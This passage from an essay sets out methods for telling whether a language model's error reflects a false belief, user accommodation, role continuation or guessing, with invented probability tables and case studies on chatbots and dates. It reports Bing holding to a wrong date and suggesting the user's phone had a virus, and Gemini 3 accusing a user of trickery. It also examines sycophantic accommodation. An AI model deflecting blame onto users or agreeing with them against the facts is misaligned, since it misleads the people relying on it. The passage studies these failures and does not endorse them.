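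The tester therefore needs another condition, in which the user suggests Melbourne. A model that now says "Melbourne" is following the user. If it says "Sydney" or "Canberra" more or less at random, the change of wording alone may have caused the original error.

She should create a neutral condition by deleting the user's opinion, which is safer than telling the model to ignore it. When Liu and colleagues added an instruction of this kind, Doubao without reasoning answered "Uncertain" about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the bare question.

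A single neutral answer is also not enough, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. The tester should also check the answer key. In this study, the key came from search passages that a language model had helped to label, and the models got only 44 to 63 per cent of the bare questions right, so some of their "errors" may have been correct.

### What each explanation predicts

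The table below assumes that something in the original conversation favoured "Sydney", such as the user's opinion, a story or the hotel brochure. Fresh conversations contain none of these. The tester runs the other tests in separate copies of the original conversation. "Unprompted use" means a task that depends on the capital without mentioning it. "Pressure" is a bare "Are you sure?", and "evidence" is an Australian government page that names Canberra. The last column shows how the model's activations should mark "Sydney is the capital". An asterisk means that another explanation in the same column predicts the same result.

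| Explanation | Fresh conversation | Paraphrase | Unprompted use | Pressure | Evidence | Internal readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbelief | Sydney | Sydney* | Sydney* | Mostly holds* | Switches* | True* |
| Accommodation | Canberra* | Sydney* | Mostly Canberra | Gives way* | Switches if the user seems to want it | False |
| Narrative continuation | Canberra* | Sydney* | Sydney within the story | Holds if the character would | No change until the story ends | False, or true within the role |
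| Overweighting of context | Canberra* | Sydney* | Sydney* | Mostly holds* | Switches* | True* |
| Guess | Varies | Varies | Varies | Gives way* | Switches* | No clear mark |

Misbelief and overweighting differ only in the first column, which shows whether the error comes from the model's weights or from the brochure. Overweighting can still lead the model to hold a false belief within a single conversation.

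Paraphrasing the question in the original conversation mostly just exposes guesses. Simply challenging the answer is not much better, since a model that backs down could have been guessing or going along with the user. Reading the model's internal state looks more useful because it directly separates misbelief from accommodation, but researchers can't do this with closed models, and the internal signal that marks truth can flip in a long role-play.

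None of the rows covers slips, the occasional errors that almost any change of wording can produce. Like accommodation, a slip should disappear in most of the fresh conversations, so the tester should also repeat the original prompt several times to tell the two apart. If the model rarely answers "Sydney" again, the error was probably a slip.

If the original question was already neutral, it contained no opinion for the model to go along with and no document for it to overweight. The remaining explanations are a false belief, a guess, a slip, or a role the model took up without being asked.

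### Putting numbers on "Sydney"

Suppose the tester thinks misbelief and accommodation equally likely at first. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Result | Probability if misbelief | Probability if accommodation | Ratio | Odds for misbelief so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" again in fresh conversations | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Relies on Sydney unprompted | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 24 to 1 |
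| Still "Sydney" after "Are you sure?" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 34 to 1 |

Odds of 34 to 1 mean a probability of about 97 per cent. The first test adds the most, giving 9 to 1 on its own, whereas the other two together give less than 4 to 1. The challenge adds the least because an accommodating model may well stand by "Sydney" too. The user suggested that answer, and "Are you sure?" doesn't clearly mean that she has changed her mind.

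Even odds are a high starting point for misbelief about a capital that capable models rarely get wrong. If the odds of misbelief started at 1 to 20, the same three results would raise them to only 1.7 to 1.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the tests to be independent given the explanation, which they aren't. Suppose an accommodating model repeats "Sydney" in a fresh conversation only when the product has carried over a note of the user's opinion. That note could also lead it to use Sydney in other tasks and stand by it when challenged, about as often as a model that believed the claim would. The second and third results would then add nothing to the first, and the odds would stay at 9 to 1. Checking for stored notes would tell us more than asking more questions.

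The calculation also leaves out other rival explanations, such as guessing. Suppose a guessing model would produce the three results with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying these gives 0.045 for guessing, compared with 0.015 for accommodation and 0.504 for misbelief. If all three explanations were equally likely at first, misbelief now has a probability of 89 per cent, and guessing is the main remaining rival. The next test should therefore be designed to detect guessing, for example by using further paraphrases.

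### Chatbots with the wrong year

Several chatbots have insisted on the wrong current year. The users in these cases hadn't suggested that year, so there was nothing to accommodate.

In *Bing*, Willison (2023) reproduced a transcript in which a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. When asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. After the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing changed the date to 12 February 2022, kept to it when challenged repeatedly, and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. In a screenshot quoted by Fortune (2023), Bing stated the contradiction in one sentence: "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

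Bing's firmness is some evidence that it wasn't guessing. But it gave the right year before the wrong one, so it doesn't seem to have had a settled view that it was 2022. By the time it named that year, it had already claimed in the conversation that the film was unreleased, and only a wrong date would let it keep arguing. It may have been continuing the text of a quarrel, which would explain the wrong date at least as well as a false belief would, so whether it held one remains undecided. Silicon Republic also noted that the shared conversations were difficult to confirm, although several users and news sites reported similar replies.

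A model may also have no single view of the year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found this in open models. They asked models for the year outright and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2022 there", where "was" treats 2022 as past and "will" treats it as future. They then put a current year in the system prompt, trying 351 different years. A small model trained to read such prompts stated the right year 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses implied that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 100 and 53 per cent.

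Bing's sentence seems to show the same split, with the date coming from one place and the sense of what lies in the future from another, though nobody has tested this on Bing. The tenses may not reflect a belief at all. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense appeared with each year in one model family's training text, and the counts closely matched the models' choices.

A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, has better evidence of a model using a false claim unprompted. While helping with a script, and without being asked about the date, the model wrote in its reasoning that the dates were "far in the future" because they were in 2025, and blamed the user's system clock. When the user did ask about the date, the model apologised for its "complete error", then wrote that 3 April 2025 was about a year away. It had agreed with the user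 but was still calculating from the wrong date. The best explanation is that the model held a false belief, at least in that conversation. One post can't show whether the trained model would make the same mistake in most new conversations.

In the third case, a model at first held to an error despite pressure and contrary evidence. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 and told it the date. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, and it said the images showed signs of AI fakery. Then he realised he had left its search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted that it was 2025 and apologised.

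Gemini 3 rejected Karpathy's word but accepted a source that he couldn't easily have faked, which is roughly how someone with a false belief should behave. An accommodating model would have agreed with him at the start. Rejecting the pasted articles was less unreasonable than it sounds, because a stranger can forge a screenshot. The model should still have worked out that time had probably passed since its training data ended. Its failure to do so makes the belief careless but doesn't show that the model lacked one.

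Misbelief is the leading explanation here. Narrative continuation is also possible, because an accusation of trickery can lead into a detective story, and the later talk of "temporal shock" reads like one. Karpathy could have tested for this by opening a new conversation and asking how old someone born in January 2000 was. With no dispute to continue, an answer of 24 would have suggested misbelief. The whole account also comes from his own posts.

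### A missing emoji and a myth about autism

There is no seahorse emoji, but many people remember one. ChatGPT became known for saying that the emoji exists and then printing a string of wrong emojis, correcting itself after each. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Google's Gemini and Meta AI correctly identified the emoji as a shared false memory. On her blog, Theia Vogel links the failure to the same false memory in people. The training text includes forums where people discuss the emoji.

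The two errors here need separate diagnoses. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* relays Brian Huang's explanation of the wrong emojis. To print a token, the model must build activations close to that token's pattern. For this emoji it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token has that pattern, so the final step presumably picks a near neighbour, such as a fish or a horse. This error is more like hitting the wrong key than mistaking a horse for a seahorse.

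The claim that the emoji exists is a better candidate for a misbelief. Many users got it by asking a plain question, and it has an obvious source in the training text. The model's corrections are also consistent with a misbelief, since a person who is sure that her keys are in her bag will change her mind after emptying it and not finding them. But the model would abandon a guess just as easily, and the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" may lead it to say yes. A tester could ask for a list of all sea creature emojis, without mentioning seahorses, in 20 fresh conversations. If most of the lists include a seahorse, the model is probably not guessing. Without such a test, I would call this only a probable misbelief.

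The evidence that language models believe popular misconceptions is thin, although these seem the easiest place to find false beliefs. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and language models on 28 items about autism. People gave the wrong answer 36.2 per cent of the time and the models 44.8 per cent. The best model, GPT-4, was wrong 41.6 per cent of the time, but it is too old to tell us much about current models. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people did worse than models on myths about psychology, so models don't simply absorb whatever people get wrong.

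People clearly did better than models on the myth that autistic people's repetitive behaviours serve no purpose. Only 13.5 per cent of the human participants agreed with it, though about a fifth of the participants were close to someone with autism, which may have helped. For a model that endorses the myth, the study supplies only an answer to a direct question, and a tendency to agree with any statement could produce the same answer. It would help to ask the model how a teacher should respond to an autistic pupil who rocks in his seat. If the model recommends stopping him and identifies no purpose the rocking could serve, it is using the myth. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the model holds a false belief, guessed, or merely agreed with the statement.

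### Three standards for a verdict

A tester could call an error a misbelief only if it meets every criterion, or once it meets enough of them. She could also ignore how many it meets and ask whether she has ruled out the rival explanations. An invented example shows the drawback of each choice. Suppose she runs five tests with independent results, and a misbelief passes each one 80 per cent of the time while a rival passes each one 30 per cent of the time. The last row uses only the fresh-conversation test from the Sydney example.

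| Standard | Misbeliefs missed | Rivals mistaken for misbeliefs |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests passed | 67% | 0.2% |
| At least four passed | 26% | 3% |
| At least three passed | 6% | 16% |
| Accommodation ruled out by fresh conversations | 10% | 10% |

Requiring every criterion almost eliminates false positives but misses two-thirds of misbeliefs. In practice it would miss more, because outsiders can't run the internal test on a closed model such as Gemini 3. None of the five cases above would count as a misbelief by this standard, and many human beliefs would fail it too.

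Requiring a cluster of marks fits Van Leeuwen's view that the marks of belief usually, but not always, occur together. This standard would probably count Gemini 3's error about the year as a false belief. But the false positive rate is higher than the table suggests, because real tests overlap. A model told to pretend passed four tests, all for the same reason. The tester also has to choose how many passes to require, and requiring three instead of four raises the false positive rate from 3 to 16 per cent.

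Ruling out rival explanations makes better use of a small number of tests. One good test does about as well as three passes out of five, and the tester can choose the next test according to which rival explanations remain. But she can only rule out explanations she has thought of. Before Huang's explanation, someone who had ruled out the five other alternatives to misbelief might have concluded that ChatGPT mistook a horse for a seahorse.

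This standard can also miss false beliefs when two causes occur together. A model might believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and also tend to agree with people. If a user then suggests Melbourne and the model says "Melbourne", a careless tester will attribute both answers to accommodation. The fresh conversations guard against this because the model would still say "Sydney" in them.

Which mistake is worse depends on the tester's purpose. A company deciding whether to retrain a model should worry more about wrongly attributing a false belief to it, while someone about to accuse a chatbot of lying should worry more about missing one.
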